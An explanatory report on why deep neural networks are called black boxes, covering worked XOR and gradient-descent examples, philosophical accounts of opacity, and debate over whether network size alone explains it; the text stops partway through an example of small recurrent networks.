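# Why deep neural networks are called black boxes

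## What is hidden in a neural network and what is not

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets during training by working through examples. Networks recognise objects in photographs, translate between languages and produce the text of chatbots. A deep network passes its input through several successive layers of calculation, and deep learning is the practice of building and training such networks. The rule a deep network uses to tell a cat from a dog is contained in its adjustable numbers after training, and no programmer writes it down.

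People commonly call deep neural networks black boxes, even though anyone with a copy of a network can print every number in it. Researchers who defend the phrase usually mean one of two things. The first is that people cannot explain in human terms what a network has learned to respond to. The second is that mathematics lacks reliable measures of how much a deep model represents, how well it will perform on new data and how quickly its training will converge.

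### How a network computes

The basic component of a network is the unit. A unit takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The result is the unit's activation. All the units in a layer take the same inputs, and their activations are the inputs of the next layer. Engineers call the layers between input and output "hidden" only because their activations are neither the network's inputs nor its outputs. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

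A very small network can show all of this. In the exclusive or (XOR) problem, there are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single weighted sum cannot solve it. For any weights and bias, the sums for 00 and 11 add up to the same total as the sums for 01 and 10, so the sums for 01 and 10 cannot both be above a threshold while the other two are both below it. The chapter *Learning Internal Representations* attributes the failure to a general property of networks without hidden units: similar inputs lead to similar outputs, whereas XOR requires identical answers for the inputs that overlap least.

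One hidden layer with two units removes the obstacle. The study notes *Deep feedforward networks* give a set of parameters that works. Both hidden units have weights of 1 on both inputs; the first has a bias of 0 and the second a bias of −1. The output adds the first activation to −2 times the second. With x₁ and x₂ for the inputs, h₁ and h₂ for the hidden activations and y for the output, the whole network is:

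h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network has nine parameters (four weights into the hidden layer, two out of it and three biases), and a person can say what each part does. The first hidden unit counts the ones. The second is active only when both inputs are 1, and its weight of −2 then cancels the count. "Both inputs are on" is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents. The course text *Breaking Through* describes a hidden layer's job as changing coordinates so that a hard problem becomes easy. In the table, the hidden layer maps the inputs 01 and 10 to the same point, (1, 0), which a straight line can separate from the other two points.

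Large networks add other kinds of connection, but they too consist of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. They have far more parameters. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, puts the number at "millions if not trillions".

### How training sets the numbers

Somebody chose the nine numbers above by hand, but nobody attempts this with larger networks. According to the textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, the human designer needs to find only a suitable general family of functions, and training picks out one member of it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists what goes into training: an architecture (the arrangement of units and layers), a set of data, an objective that measures performance, and a rule for updating the parameters.

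In the simplest case the data are inputs paired with right answers, such as photographs with the names of the animals in them. The objective is usually a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs depart from the right answers. The updating rule is some form of gradient descent. For each parameter, the computer works out how much the loss would change if that parameter rose very slightly; the list of all these rates of change is the gradient. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

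new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

Suppose that in the XOR network the output weight on h₂ starts at −1 instead of −2 and the other eight numbers are already right. The network then outputs 1 for the input 11, where it should output 0, and gets the other three inputs right. If the loss is the average squared error over the four inputs, it is 0.25, and its rate of change with respect to the faulty weight is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step moves the weight from −1 to −1.25, and the loss falls to about 0.14. Each further step removes a quarter of the remaining error, so after ten steps the weight is about −1.94.

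Real training usually starts from random values, changes all the parameters at once, and computes each step from a small batch of examples. Nothing in the procedure steers the parameters towards numbers that a person would find tidy. According to the notes that supply the XOR solution, training would not necessarily arrive at such clean parameters, even for a problem with only four possible inputs.

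A network with enough parameters can memorise the examples used to train it (the training data), so a low loss on them may not show that it will do well on new examples. Engineers therefore keep back other examples from the same source, the test data, and measure the error on those as well. The difference between the two errors is the generalisation gap. The XOR problem needs no test data because its four training examples cover every possible input, whereas a network that classifies photographs will be used almost entirely on photographs that were not in its training data.

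### What engineers mean by a black box

The modern term grew out of radar research in the Second World War, when engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology housed amplifiers and filters in black-speckled enclosures. W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, gave the idea a general form in 1956 by imagining a sealed device of alien origin. An experimenter may flip its switches, press its buttons and note what happens, but has only the resulting record of inputs and outputs to work from. That record may be enough to predict what the device will do, but it cannot establish what is inside, because many different mechanisms would produce the same record. Norbert Wiener, another founder of the field, contrasted the black box with the white box, a system built to a known structural plan.

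By this standard, a network is not a black box to people who have a copy of it, because they can read every weight, record every activation for a given input, and change one number and run the calculation again. It is not quite Wiener's white box either, since its developers planned the architecture but training set the parameter values. A customer who can reach the network only through a website is in the position of Ashby's experimenter, able only to supply inputs and observe outputs.

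The label "black box" covers several situations. In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity.

Secrecy can make even a simple system opaque. Doboszewski and Elder give the example of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Its documentation indicates that it is simple enough to follow, but it is a black box to outsiders because the company that owns it keeps it private.

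Whether technical illiteracy makes a network opaque depends on who is asking. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) distinguishes a network's engineers and developers from its lay users, and counts the people it makes decisions about among the lay users. An engineer correcting a fault wants to know how the training settings affect performance, while a person the system has turned down wants to know which facts about them counted. That person would learn nothing from a printout of the weights, and few people in that position would know how to begin reading one.

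Scale and complexity remain when secrecy and illiteracy are gone. Ras and colleagues observe that a decision tree, which is a chain of if-then questions, yields the explanation of its decision to anyone who follows the steps, and that a deep network does not. Publishing the weights would end the secrecy, and training more people to read code would reduce the illiteracy. Neither would help an expert who already has the weights and still cannot say why the network gave the answer it did. The rest of the argument about black boxes concerns that expert. (Whether the sheer number of parameters is the cause is a separate question.)

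### Opacity relative to a knower

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives an influential definition of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if and only if the agent does not then know every "epistemically relevant" element of it, which roughly means every element relevant to knowing or justifying the result. The process is essentially opaque to the agent if the agent's nature rules out ever knowing all of these elements.

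By this definition, a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. It can be transparent to someone else, or become transparent to the same person later. The XOR network is transparent to a reader who has followed the table. Humphreys held that most computational processes in science are essentially opaque to human beings, because no person could examine and justify every step.

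A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) restates the idea and adds that the person responsible for a decision must be able to follow the process in time. Opacity then depends partly on how long the process takes to follow, and that time has to be weighed against the value of the result. The post notes that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which work by repeated random sampling, even though the simulations were inscrutable in practice.

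Beisbart (2021) points out in *Opacity thought through* that the definition does not settle which elements are relevant or what it takes to know them. If the elements are large, such as the complete state of a simulation at a given moment, there are few of them and a scientist can know a good deal about them. If they are as small as single additions, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Either way, the process may not count as opaque.

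The same difficulty arises for networks. An engineer can easily describe a network layer by layer, and hardly anyone needs to know the result of the four-millionth multiplication. Beisbart discusses a revised definition by the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, which amounts to calling a computation opaque if nobody can check its correctness by hand. This captures a real feature of simulations, but Beisbart finds it too narrow. It also seems to miss the main concern about networks, since people who call a network a black box are rarely worried about arithmetic errors.

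Beisbart proposes instead that a method is more opaque the harder it is for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition is useful here because it lets us compare how opaque different methods are, and because it focuses on whether people understand the outcomes rather than whether they have the details.

### The objection that nothing is hidden

Some researchers think "opaque" is the wrong word for a system that anyone with a copy can inspect so thoroughly. Simon and colleagues write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden". In many sciences, researchers have to infer a system's governing equations from observation. In deep learning, they have the equations from the start and can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value as the network learns. Simon and colleagues see the central challenge as complexity rather than opacity, because the ingredients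 are simple to state but together produce nonlinear behaviour that depends on a very large number of interacting quantities.

Nguyen similarly argues that a physicist's model may fail because it misdescribes the material object, but a network is itself mathematics and code, so there is no such gap between model and object. Instead, the network's intelligibility limits prediction. The philosopher Søgaard (2023) even remarks in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* that "in a sense, DNNs [deep neural networks] are not opaque at all".

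Simon and colleagues' claim is only about what stands in the way of a scientific theory of deep learning. They do not argue that anyone can currently read a trained network, and their introduction calls deep learning "famously a black-box learning method".

The usual reply is that someone can have access to the numbers without knowing what matters about them. Humphreys illustrates this with an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. If a computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce a huge amount of computer tape. Nothing on the tape would be marked as turbulence or temperature, the properties of water that interest people, so someone could have the entire record and not know whether the water was hot.

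The XOR network is a small example of this. Changing both weights into the first hidden unit from 1 to 3, and the weight out of it from 1 to ⅓, leaves the output the same for every input, because the two changes cancel. A single weight therefore has no meaning on its own, because its effect depends on the other weights. A printout of the weights also doesn't show which differences between two lists of numbers change what the network does.

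In one respect, networks are harder to understand than Weinberg's water, because physicists already had the concepts of temperature and entropy and knew what to look for on the tape. Humphreys notes that some simulations produce large-scale patterns for which scientists need new descriptions, and networks appear to be closer to that case. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti 2026) reports that Humphreys later concluded that in deep networks, people build the hardware and choose the architecture, but the computer constructs the details of the internal representations. Those representations may not match any concept people have.

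This dispute is partly about words. Burrell counted complexity as a source of opacity, while Simon and colleagues contrasted the two, and both descriptions fit an expert who has all the numbers but cannot interpret them. The objection also has substance, because more analysis would not help if the obstacle were secrecy or a physical barrier. Since the obstacle is complexity, researchers can run any experiment they like on a network, repeat it exactly, and hope to find simpler regularities. This is a reason to expect progress, but it does not show that networks are already understood.

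### Comparison with human experts

A network's opacity matters in practice mainly when something more transparent could do the same job, and often the alternative is a person. Søgaard uses an invented case to argue that networks are more transparent than people. Mary, a doctor, has by coincidence seen sleep apnea (a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep) only in patients with bushy eyebrows. A new patient, Eric, has bushy eyebrows and complains of shallow breathing at night. Mary diagnoses sleep apnea, and Eric, who noticed Mary looking at his eyebrows, suspects that they were the reason for the diagnosis.

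Eric has no good way to find out. Mary may be unaware of the bias, and Søgaard cites evidence that people's reports on their own reasoning are unreliable. Nobody can follow the calculation in Mary's brain either. People can spell out words through electrodes on the scalp with better than 90% accuracy, but brain recordings do not reveal the computations behind a diagnosis. If a network had made the diagnosis, somebody could print out every step. There would be too many steps to take in, but the same would be true of the steps in Mary's brain if anyone could access them.

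A developer who keeps the training data and a log of the order in which the network processed it can run the training again. Nobody can recreate Mary's education or her experience with former patients, and she may have forgotten most of it.

The comparison holds for the mechanism, and for someone who has access to the network, but it is less persuasive about how people ordinarily understand one another. *Humans as blackboxes, machines as transparent* (2019) quotes a critic of an automated welfare system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Defenders of the system had claimed that only large amounts of data could reveal what goes on in a caseworker's head. The critic replies that treating human decisions as inaccessible means giving up a social commitment to try to understand each other. Eric can ask Mary about the eyebrows, and Mary can reconsider the diagnosis. Her answer may be wrong, as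 Søgaard would point out, but the exchange still has some value.

Søgaard allows that there may be other reasons to prefer a human doctor, such as more robust performance, a different legal status or the dignity of the patient. Eric's access to the network also depends on who holds it. If the hospital bought it from a company that keeps the weights private, he can inspect neither the network nor Mary's brain.

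## The two sources of opacity, and other ways to divide it

The two meanings of "black box" given at the start of this report point to two sources of opacity that remain even for an expert with a complete copy of a network. People cannot read the features the network has learned (the semantic source), and mathematics lacks reliable measures (the missing measures).

### Features that people cannot read

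Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* calls a system semantically opaque when the format in which it stores and handles information keeps people from giving a meaning to what it has learned. A rule-based program might store the rule "if it has feathers, it is a bird", in which each term refers to something. A deep network stores numerical parameters. Their values were set during training to make the prediction error small, and they have no standard interpretation beyond that.

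Semantic opacity can arise because nobody has an interpretation of the model, because the person concerned lacks the background or mental capacity to follow one, or because the interpretation is clear but does not suit their purpose. For example, knowing that a unit responds to diagonal edges might help an engineer debug an image classifier but be of no use to a radiologist who wants to know about a tumour.

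Facchini and Termine also separate the content of the stored information from the inferences a system performs on it. In the XOR network, "both inputs are on" is content, and subtracting twice that feature's value from the number of inputs that are on is the inference. In a network with thousands of features, a person could name them all and still not be able to follow how they combine.

### Measures that mathematics lacks

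A diagnostic measure is a quantity that researchers compute from a model or its training to find out how expressive the model is, how well it generalises or how fast it converges.

Expressiveness is the richness of the functions or distinctions a network represents. The word can refer to the most an architecture could represent with any parameters, or to what one trained network does represent. Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Theoretical Analysis of Transformation Complexity of ReLU DNNs*, propose a measure for trained networks. They record which ReLU units are on for each input and use entropy to quantify the variety of the resulting patterns. The calculation doesn't require knowing what any unit represents. In the XOR network, the input 00 leaves both hidden units off, 01 and 10 turn on only h₁, and 11 turns on both. If the four inputs are equally likely, the three patterns have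 probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. A network that applied the same linear calculation to every input would score zero.

Training converges as it approaches a state where the loss no longer falls appreciably. In the earlier example of gradient descent with one faulty weight, each step removed a quarter of the remaining error, so a person can calculate before training begins that the weight will come within 0.01 of its target after 17 steps.

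Engineers can estimate the generalisation gap using test data kept out of training. A theoretical measure would let them calculate the gap from the network, its training data and its training settings, and would help explain why the gap is large or small.

Researchers have proposed many measures of all these kinds for real deep networks. What they lack is measures they can depend on.

### Where the division comes from

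A version of the division appears throughout the papers of the computer scientist Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a second network to split an image classifier's score into contributions from separate visual concepts, such as the parts of an animal. "Quantitative" here refers to how much each concept adds to one prediction, not to expressiveness or generalisation, so the paper's title is closer to the later division than its content is.

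A year later, Liang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Consistency Between Neural Networks and Beyond*, pointed to a lack of mathematical tools for diagnosing what the intermediate layers of a network represent. They argued that accuracy on test data cannot diagnose this, because test examples may have leaked into training or the datasets may have shifted. They sorted earlier research into visual or semantic explanation, the training of networks that are explainable from the start, and "mathematical evaluation of the representation capacity". Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*, used the same three categories. Both papers put generalisation under representation capacity, along with studies of robustness and of how much information a network retains about its input.

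Ren and colleagues reduced the scheme to semantic explanation and the analysis of representation capacity, and again placed generalisation under capacity. None of these surveys has a heading for convergence speed. The closest match is a separate list, in Ren and colleagues' paper, of studies on the difficulty of learning a network. Some of those studies prove that training even very small networks is NP-hard, which means it is believed that no fast method works in every case. Convergence speed is how fast gradient descent lowers the loss on the data that engineers actually use, which these worst-case proofs do not cover.

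Later papers deal more with learning speed and generalisation. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks that generalise better usually learn simple concepts sooner. *Technical Report* (2025), which continues this research, is entirely about quantifying generalisation. The list of expressiveness, generalisation and convergence is therefore broader than the 2019 and 2022 headings, which centre on representation.

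Marcianò, Chen and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *Deep Neural Networks as the Semi-classical Limit of Topological Quantum Neural Networks*. They write that people consider networks black boxes partly because networks "miss a principled model of their operation" and partly because humans cannot easily read how they work internally. They connect the missing model with generalisation and verifiability, and the unreadable internals with explainable AI, which develops tools for explaining the outputs of AI systems. They quote the journalist Kevin Hartnett, who noted that builders know in advance how much weight a skyscraper will support, whereas network designers have to test their designs. Marcianò and colleagues hope to supply the missing model with mathematics from quantum physics. Their proposal is speculative, but the distinction does not depend on it. The distinction is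 also narrower than the list of three measures, because the model they want is one of generalisation.

Current research has a comparable split. Simon and colleagues call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics" and discuss it alongside mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Interpretability researchers often discover concrete phenomena that theorists then try to derive from first principles. The two fields correspond only roughly to the division between meanings and measures, since some interpretability researchers also want a full explanatory theory, while others mostly want targeted interventions in particular cases.

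### A dictionary and a formula

A thought experiment can show that the two sources are conceptually distinct. Nora and Karim each have a copy of a network that names the birds in photographs. Nora also has a perfect dictionary of the network's features, with entries such as "hooked beak", "red patch on the wing" and "reeds in the background". Karim has an exact formula that takes the weights, the training data, the training settings and a description of where the photographs come from, and returns the network's error rate on new photographs from that source, say 7.3%.

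Nora knows that the network relies partly on reeds. Whether this reliance causes many mistakes depends on how often the wrong birds sit in reeds, and the dictionary has no entry for that. Suppose a simpler classifier has a single feature, redness, and calls a tomato ripe if it is red enough. Its developers trained it on ten tomatoes from one farm, and it gets all ten right. On Farm A, all ripe tomatoes are red and all unripe ones are green, so the classifier makes no mistakes. On Farm B, a fifth of all tomatoes are ripe and yellow, and the classifier wrongly calls them unripe. A random sample of ten tomatoes from Farm B has about an 11% chance of containing no yellow ones, so the ten training tomatoes could have come from either farm. The dictionary has the same entry in both cases, but the generalisation gap is zero on Farm A and 20 percentage points on Farm B.

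A good dictionary could still give Nora hints. An entry reading "looks like training photograph 4,812" would suggest that the network has memorised an example, and thousands of such entries would be a bad sign, though she could not calculate an error rate from them.

Karim knows the network's error rate but cannot name any feature it uses. Engineers are often in nearly the same position. If a network gets 7% of 10,000 held-back photographs wrong, its true error rate is probably within about half a percentage point of 7%, and engineers can estimate this without knowing what the network looks for. Karim also cannot infer the features from the error rate, because two networks could have the same error rate even if one relied mainly on beaks and the other on wings. Liang and colleagues observe that networks trained on the same data from different starting conditions usually end up with different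 representations.

Marcianò and colleagues give a more general reason why Karim's formula could work without Nora's dictionary. A network receives an image as a pattern of bits and has no access to the categories that people impose on it, so a theory of generalisation can leave those categories out. They add that a successful network may detect patterns that human observers cannot, as AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, appears to do. It might then be possible to write the formula but not some of the dictionary's entries. They do not expect such a theory to replace explanations meant for people, which must use concepts that people share.

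Nobody has such a dictionary or formula for a large network. The thought experiment leaves open whether the research needed to get one would, in practice, also produce much of the other.

### How philosophers divide opacity

Philosophers have mostly divided opacity by which part of a system or its history people fail to understand. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes the algorithm, the code that implements it and a particular run of that code. Doboszewski and Elder report that the philosopher Florian Boge separates what a network learns from how it learns. Søgaard separates the reasons for an output from the origin of the parameters. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish the opacity of a network's predictions from that of its learning.

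| Author | Kind of opacity | What people do not know | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boge | What-opacity | What the network has learned | Semantic source |
| Boge | How-opacity | How training changes the network's function in response to data | Convergence, in part |
| Søgaard | Inference-opacity | Why a given input leads to a given output | Semantic source |
| Søgaard | Training-opacity | How the training data led to the parameter values | Convergence, loosely |
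| Creel | Functional | Which algorithm the system carries out | Semantic source, for the learned algorithm |
| Creel | Structural | How the code realises the algorithm | None |
| Creel | Run | What happened in one run, with its hardware and data | None |
| Stein and Raidl | Prediction opacity | Which real-world patterns the network encodes | Semantic source |
| Stein and Raidl | Learning opacity | How the weights behave during training | Convergence and part of generalisation |

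The divisions overlap most on the semantic source. Nora's dictionary would remove much of what-opacity and prediction opacity, because both concern the patterns a network has learned. Inference-opacity is somewhat wider, because to explain why one photograph led to the answer "heron", Nora would also have to follow how the features combine.

The division into two sources leaves out Creel's structural and run opacity because it assumes that the code is correct and that the hardware ran it properly. Scientists cannot always assume this. Creel's examples include the Large Hadron Collider, where software discards all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions that the detectors register every second. A fault in the algorithm, the code or the hardware could cause the software to discard the interesting ones. Creel also notes that a machine learning system has at least two algorithms,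 one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. An engineer may know the learning algorithm thoroughly but very little about the learned one.

Three of the terms in the table concern training, but they cover different things. Training-opacity is about how particular data produced particular parameters. Learning opacity is about how the weights behave over time, and Stein and Raidl explicitly include convergence speed in it. They also include benign overfitting, in which a network fits its training data almost perfectly, noise included, and still does well on new data. Learning opacity therefore overlaps with the missing measures more than any other category in the table does. It leaves out how much an architecture could represent, which does not depend on any particular course of training.

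A lack of generalisation measures does not fit neatly into any of these categories, as the tomato classifier shows. Suppose its training procedure sets the threshold halfway between the reddest unripe tomato and the palest ripe one. A person can then say what the classifier learned, why it accepts or rejects any tomato, and how the ten examples determined its only parameter. They can also check the code and the hardware. The classifier is transparent in every sense listed in the table, but its generalisation gap could still be zero or 20 points.

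Error on new data depends on the source of the data as well as on the network. Facchini and Termine have a category for the relation between a model and the world, which they call link opacity. A model used in science is link opaque when it fails to reveal the causes, mechanisms or laws behind a phenomenon. A network could be opaque in this sense even if scientists knew its error rate exactly.

### Gaps in theory and opacity of the object

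The tomato example also supports an objection. The classifier has no hidden workings, and the missing knowledge is a fact about a farm. A critic could say that the missing measures are similarly a gap in mathematics, not a form of opacity in the network. The ancient Greeks found prime numbers with a simple procedure of crossing out multiples, but mathematicians did not prove how quickly the primes thin out until 1896. Hardly anyone would say that the procedure was a black box until then.

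Whether the critic is right depends partly on the definition of opacity. Humphreys' definition concerns the relevant elements of a process. Read strictly, it supports the critic, because a theorem about generalisation is not an element of the process that turns a photograph into the name of a bird. Beisbart's definition makes a method more opaque the harder it is for people to understand why its outcomes arise. That includes why a network with enough parameters to memorise its training data can still name new birds correctly. Applying the word "opacity" to ignorance of the most an architecture could represent is a stretch, because that limit concerns a whole family of networks, most of which nobody will ever train.

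Stein and Raidl offer evidence against the critic. Researchers know the exact rule that updates a network's weights, but before training they typically find it very difficult to predict even the general effects of a given method for choosing the starting weights. Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, because removing them would fundamentally change how networks learn. If so, the phrase "gap in theory" is misleading, because it suggests that someone will eventually fill the gap.

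Stein and Raidl's conclusion is tentative and rests on a comparison with complex systems in nature. They acknowledge that such systems can sometimes be described precisely at a coarser level. Ecologists cannot derive what will happen to each predator and each prey animal, but they can write equations for the two populations. A network's error rate is also a coarse property, and it may turn out to be easier to analyze than the paths of the individual weights.

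The critic can also draw on Doboszewski and Elder, who argue that scientists can establish the reliability of an opaque method without examining its internal workings. For machine learning in black hole imaging, their condition is that other methods provide independent checks on the results. If such checks establish how often a method errs, its users may not need a formula for the error. But the checks also work without names for the features. Users can therefore sometimes manage without either kind of knowledge, which is no reason to count only one kind of ignorance as opacity.

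The semantic source also has gaps in theory. Zhou and colleagues point out that there is no universally accepted definition of the concepts a network encodes, so the compilers of Nora's dictionary would first have to decide what counts as an entry. A critic who refused to call any gap in theory "opacity" would have to exclude part of the semantic source as well. It seems more reasonable to accept that the missing measures are a gap in theory, and to call such a gap opacity when the missing theory would explain why a particular network behaves as it does. Generalisation and convergence then belong to the black box problem. Expressiveness belongs to it mainly when the question is what a trained network represents, rather than what its architecture could represent.

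## Whether size alone makes a network opaque

Many researchers blame the opacity of deep networks on the number of parameters. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard defends a version of this view, arguing that size is enough to make a model's predictions inexplicable and that the other properties people usually blame are not enough. The claim concerns inference-opacity (not knowing why an input leads to an output).

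If Søgaard is right, researchers who simplify a network's weights or activation functions will not make it transparent unless they also make it much smaller. The semantic source of opacity would then result largely from size.

### Adding one property to a transparent model

To find out what makes a deep network opaque, Søgaard starts with a model that everyone finds transparent, adds one property, and asks whether the result is opaque. If it is, the property is sufficient for opacity. Søgaard points out that the reverse test, removing a property from a deep network to see whether it becomes transparent, fails if opacity has several causes. Similarly, shortening the sentences of a book does not make it easy to read if its topic is also difficult.

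Søgaard gives the example of a small decision tree that sorts coloured objects. If the object is red, the tree outputs 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box. If it is blue, the tree outputs 0 for a cylinder and 1 for a box. With "red" and "box" each coded as 1, this is the XOR problem again.

A small Naive Bayes classifier learns how common each feature is in each class and combines the features as if they were independent within a class. Suppose two classes are equally common, and boxes make up 90% of class 1 and 50% of class 0, with cylinders making up the rest. A new box belongs to class 1 with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. For a cylinder, the probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. A person can work out the learned numbers and the predictions by hand.

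According to Søgaard, a decision tree or a Naive Bayes model becomes opaque when it is made large enough. Nobody can keep track of a tree with a million nested questions. A person can read the probabilities in a Naive Bayes model one at a time, but Søgaard uses film reviews to argue that there can be too many to consider together. A favourable review of 50 words might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and anyone can grasp that four outweigh two. A review of 100 words might contain eight positive words and four negative ones. As reviews get longer, the relevant words eventually exceed what a reader can hold in short-term memory, and for some problems no accurate model relies on only a few of them.

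Søgaard also notes that size makes it harder to tell whether two networks compute the same function. An engineer can arrange the units in a hidden layer of 10 in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders without changing the network's outputs, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. This is weaker evidence about size than it seems, because the reorderings are possible only when units have no names, and they do not make any single network harder to read. A Naive Bayes classifier with 10 features cannot be reordered this way, because each probability belongs to a named feature.

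Continuous values do not make a model opaque on their own. Naive Bayes works with continuous probabilities, and a decision tree that splits people by whether they are over six feet tall is easy to follow.

Nonlinearity passes too, since decision trees are nonlinear. Søgaard compares the ReLU to a simple tax system, in which a rate applies only above a threshold, and gives a chain of two thresholded functions:

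f(x) = 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and x otherwise
g(x) = 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) is above 15, and x otherwise

| x | f(x) | g(x) | Formula for g in this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | x, for x up to 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 83 | 4x + 3, for x above 15 and up to 30 |
| 40 | 124 | 499 | 12x + 19, for x above 30 |

The comparison with ReLUs is loose, because g jumps from 123 to about 379 as x passes 30, while the output of a ReLU network is continuous in its input. But the chain is still no harder to trace than a small tree.

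The last candidate is the hidden units' lack of assigned meanings, which Søgaard calls instrumentality. Søgaard replies that scientists use compound quantities all the time. Mass is volume times density, and a small tree with a question about mass is as clear as one with a question about volume. Clustering methods sort data into groups that need not match any category in the world, and researchers usually count those methods as transparent. (Søgaard also considers order-dependent training, which affects how the parameters arose but not how the finished network makes a prediction.)

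Critics can object that a long chain of ReLUs is much harder to follow than a chain of two, or that a mixture of 500 inputs means less to people than mass does. Søgaard replies that both difficulties come from size, meaning the number of steps or inputs.

### Properties in combination

Søgaard considers the objection that several properties might together make a network opaque even if none does so alone. He replies that not all deep networks have all the properties, since some have binary weights and some omit the nonlinear functions. Other methods, such as online random forests (collections of decision trees updated as data arrive), share several of the properties with deep networks and are still considered transparent. Søgaard also reports finding no example in the literature of a small model with opaque predictions, and proposes a "bold empirical hypothesis" that there are none. He acknowledges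 having no proof that size is the only sufficient cause of opacity.

The objection is stronger than these replies suggest, because a nonlinear model can give a person more to consider than a linear model with the same number of inputs. A linear model with 20 yes-or-no inputs can be described completely with 21 numbers, because each input adds the same amount whatever the others are. If the inputs can interact in any way, a complete description may need a table with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows.

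Depth has a similar effect. The function t(x) = 2max(0, x) − 4max(0, x − ½) uses two ReLUs and rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes to 1. Feeding the output back in doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph, so applying t ten times, with 20 ReLUs in all, produces 1,024 pieces. A person can still understand the result because every step applies the same function, but training does not guarantee such repetition.

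The example of mass also makes the test too easy, because people already have the concept of mass, so a tree that uses it does not contain a variable without a meaning. A fairer test would add a question such as whether 0.7 times a patient's height minus 1.3 times their age plus 0.2 times their shoe size exceeds 40. The tree would still be tiny and easy to apply, but a person might not be able to say why that quantity should decide the diagnosis.

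Nguyen argues that the lack of interpretability "extends beyond mere complexity", because large collections of molecules are complex too. On this view, the main difficulty is that a network's features are positions in a high-dimensional space with no ready interpretation, whereas a molecule has a chemical formula and an electron has mass and spin.

### Models that people can read in parts

A huge Naive Bayes classifier may be opaque in a different way from a deep network. A spam filter that checks for 215 words, for example, has 431 parameters: the frequency of each word in spam, its frequency in ordinary mail, and the overall share of spam. Few people could hold all of these in mind. But if "prize" appears in 20% of spam and 1% of ordinary mail, its presence multiplies the odds of spam by 20, regardless of the other words in the message. A reader can work this out from those two frequencies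 without looking at the other 429 parameters.

Zerilli (2020), in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, has terms for the difference. A model is fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and intelligible if a person can inspect it, even if only a piece at a time. A small linear model is both. A linear model with thousands of inputs is no longer fathomable but remains intelligible. Deep networks, in Zerilli's view, are not fathomable and not readily intelligible either. (The terms vary between authors. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, use "intelligibility" for the possibility of making targeted changes to a model's components.)

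Søgaard rejects the distinction, at least as Zerilli draws it. Suppose a small Naive Bayes classifier gives the probability that a product review is positive, and a second step outputs "confident" if that probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. The combination is nonlinear but easy to understand, so linearity cannot be what makes a model intelligible. Søgaard adds that engineers can generally translate a deep network into a decision tree. If deep networks were always unintelligible, decision trees would have to be too, and only size could explain why some trees are easy to read.

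Neither argument seems decisive. In the passage Søgaard quotes, Zerilli says that linear models stay intelligible however large they are, which does not imply that every nonlinear model is unintelligible. Zerilli places long lists of rules, which are nonlinear, in the middle category. The translation argument leaves out how much converting a network can enlarge it. The small network in the folding example has 20 ReLUs, but writing it as a tree with one branch for each straight piece would take 1,024 branches, so the tree would be hard to read because of its size.

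### Small networks that resist explanation

A small network that experts could not explain would count against Søgaard's hypothesis. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, is a collection of candidates. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. The group has spent most of its time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks are recurrent, meaning they read the list one number at a time and feed the hidden activations back in at each step.

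With two numbers, the task is to point to the smaller one, and a network with two hidden units and 10 parameters is enough. The researchers' analysis of a trained network led them to a tidier version that is always right. After it reads x₀ and then x₁, its two hidden units hold

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₀)
h₂ = max(0, x₀ − x₁)

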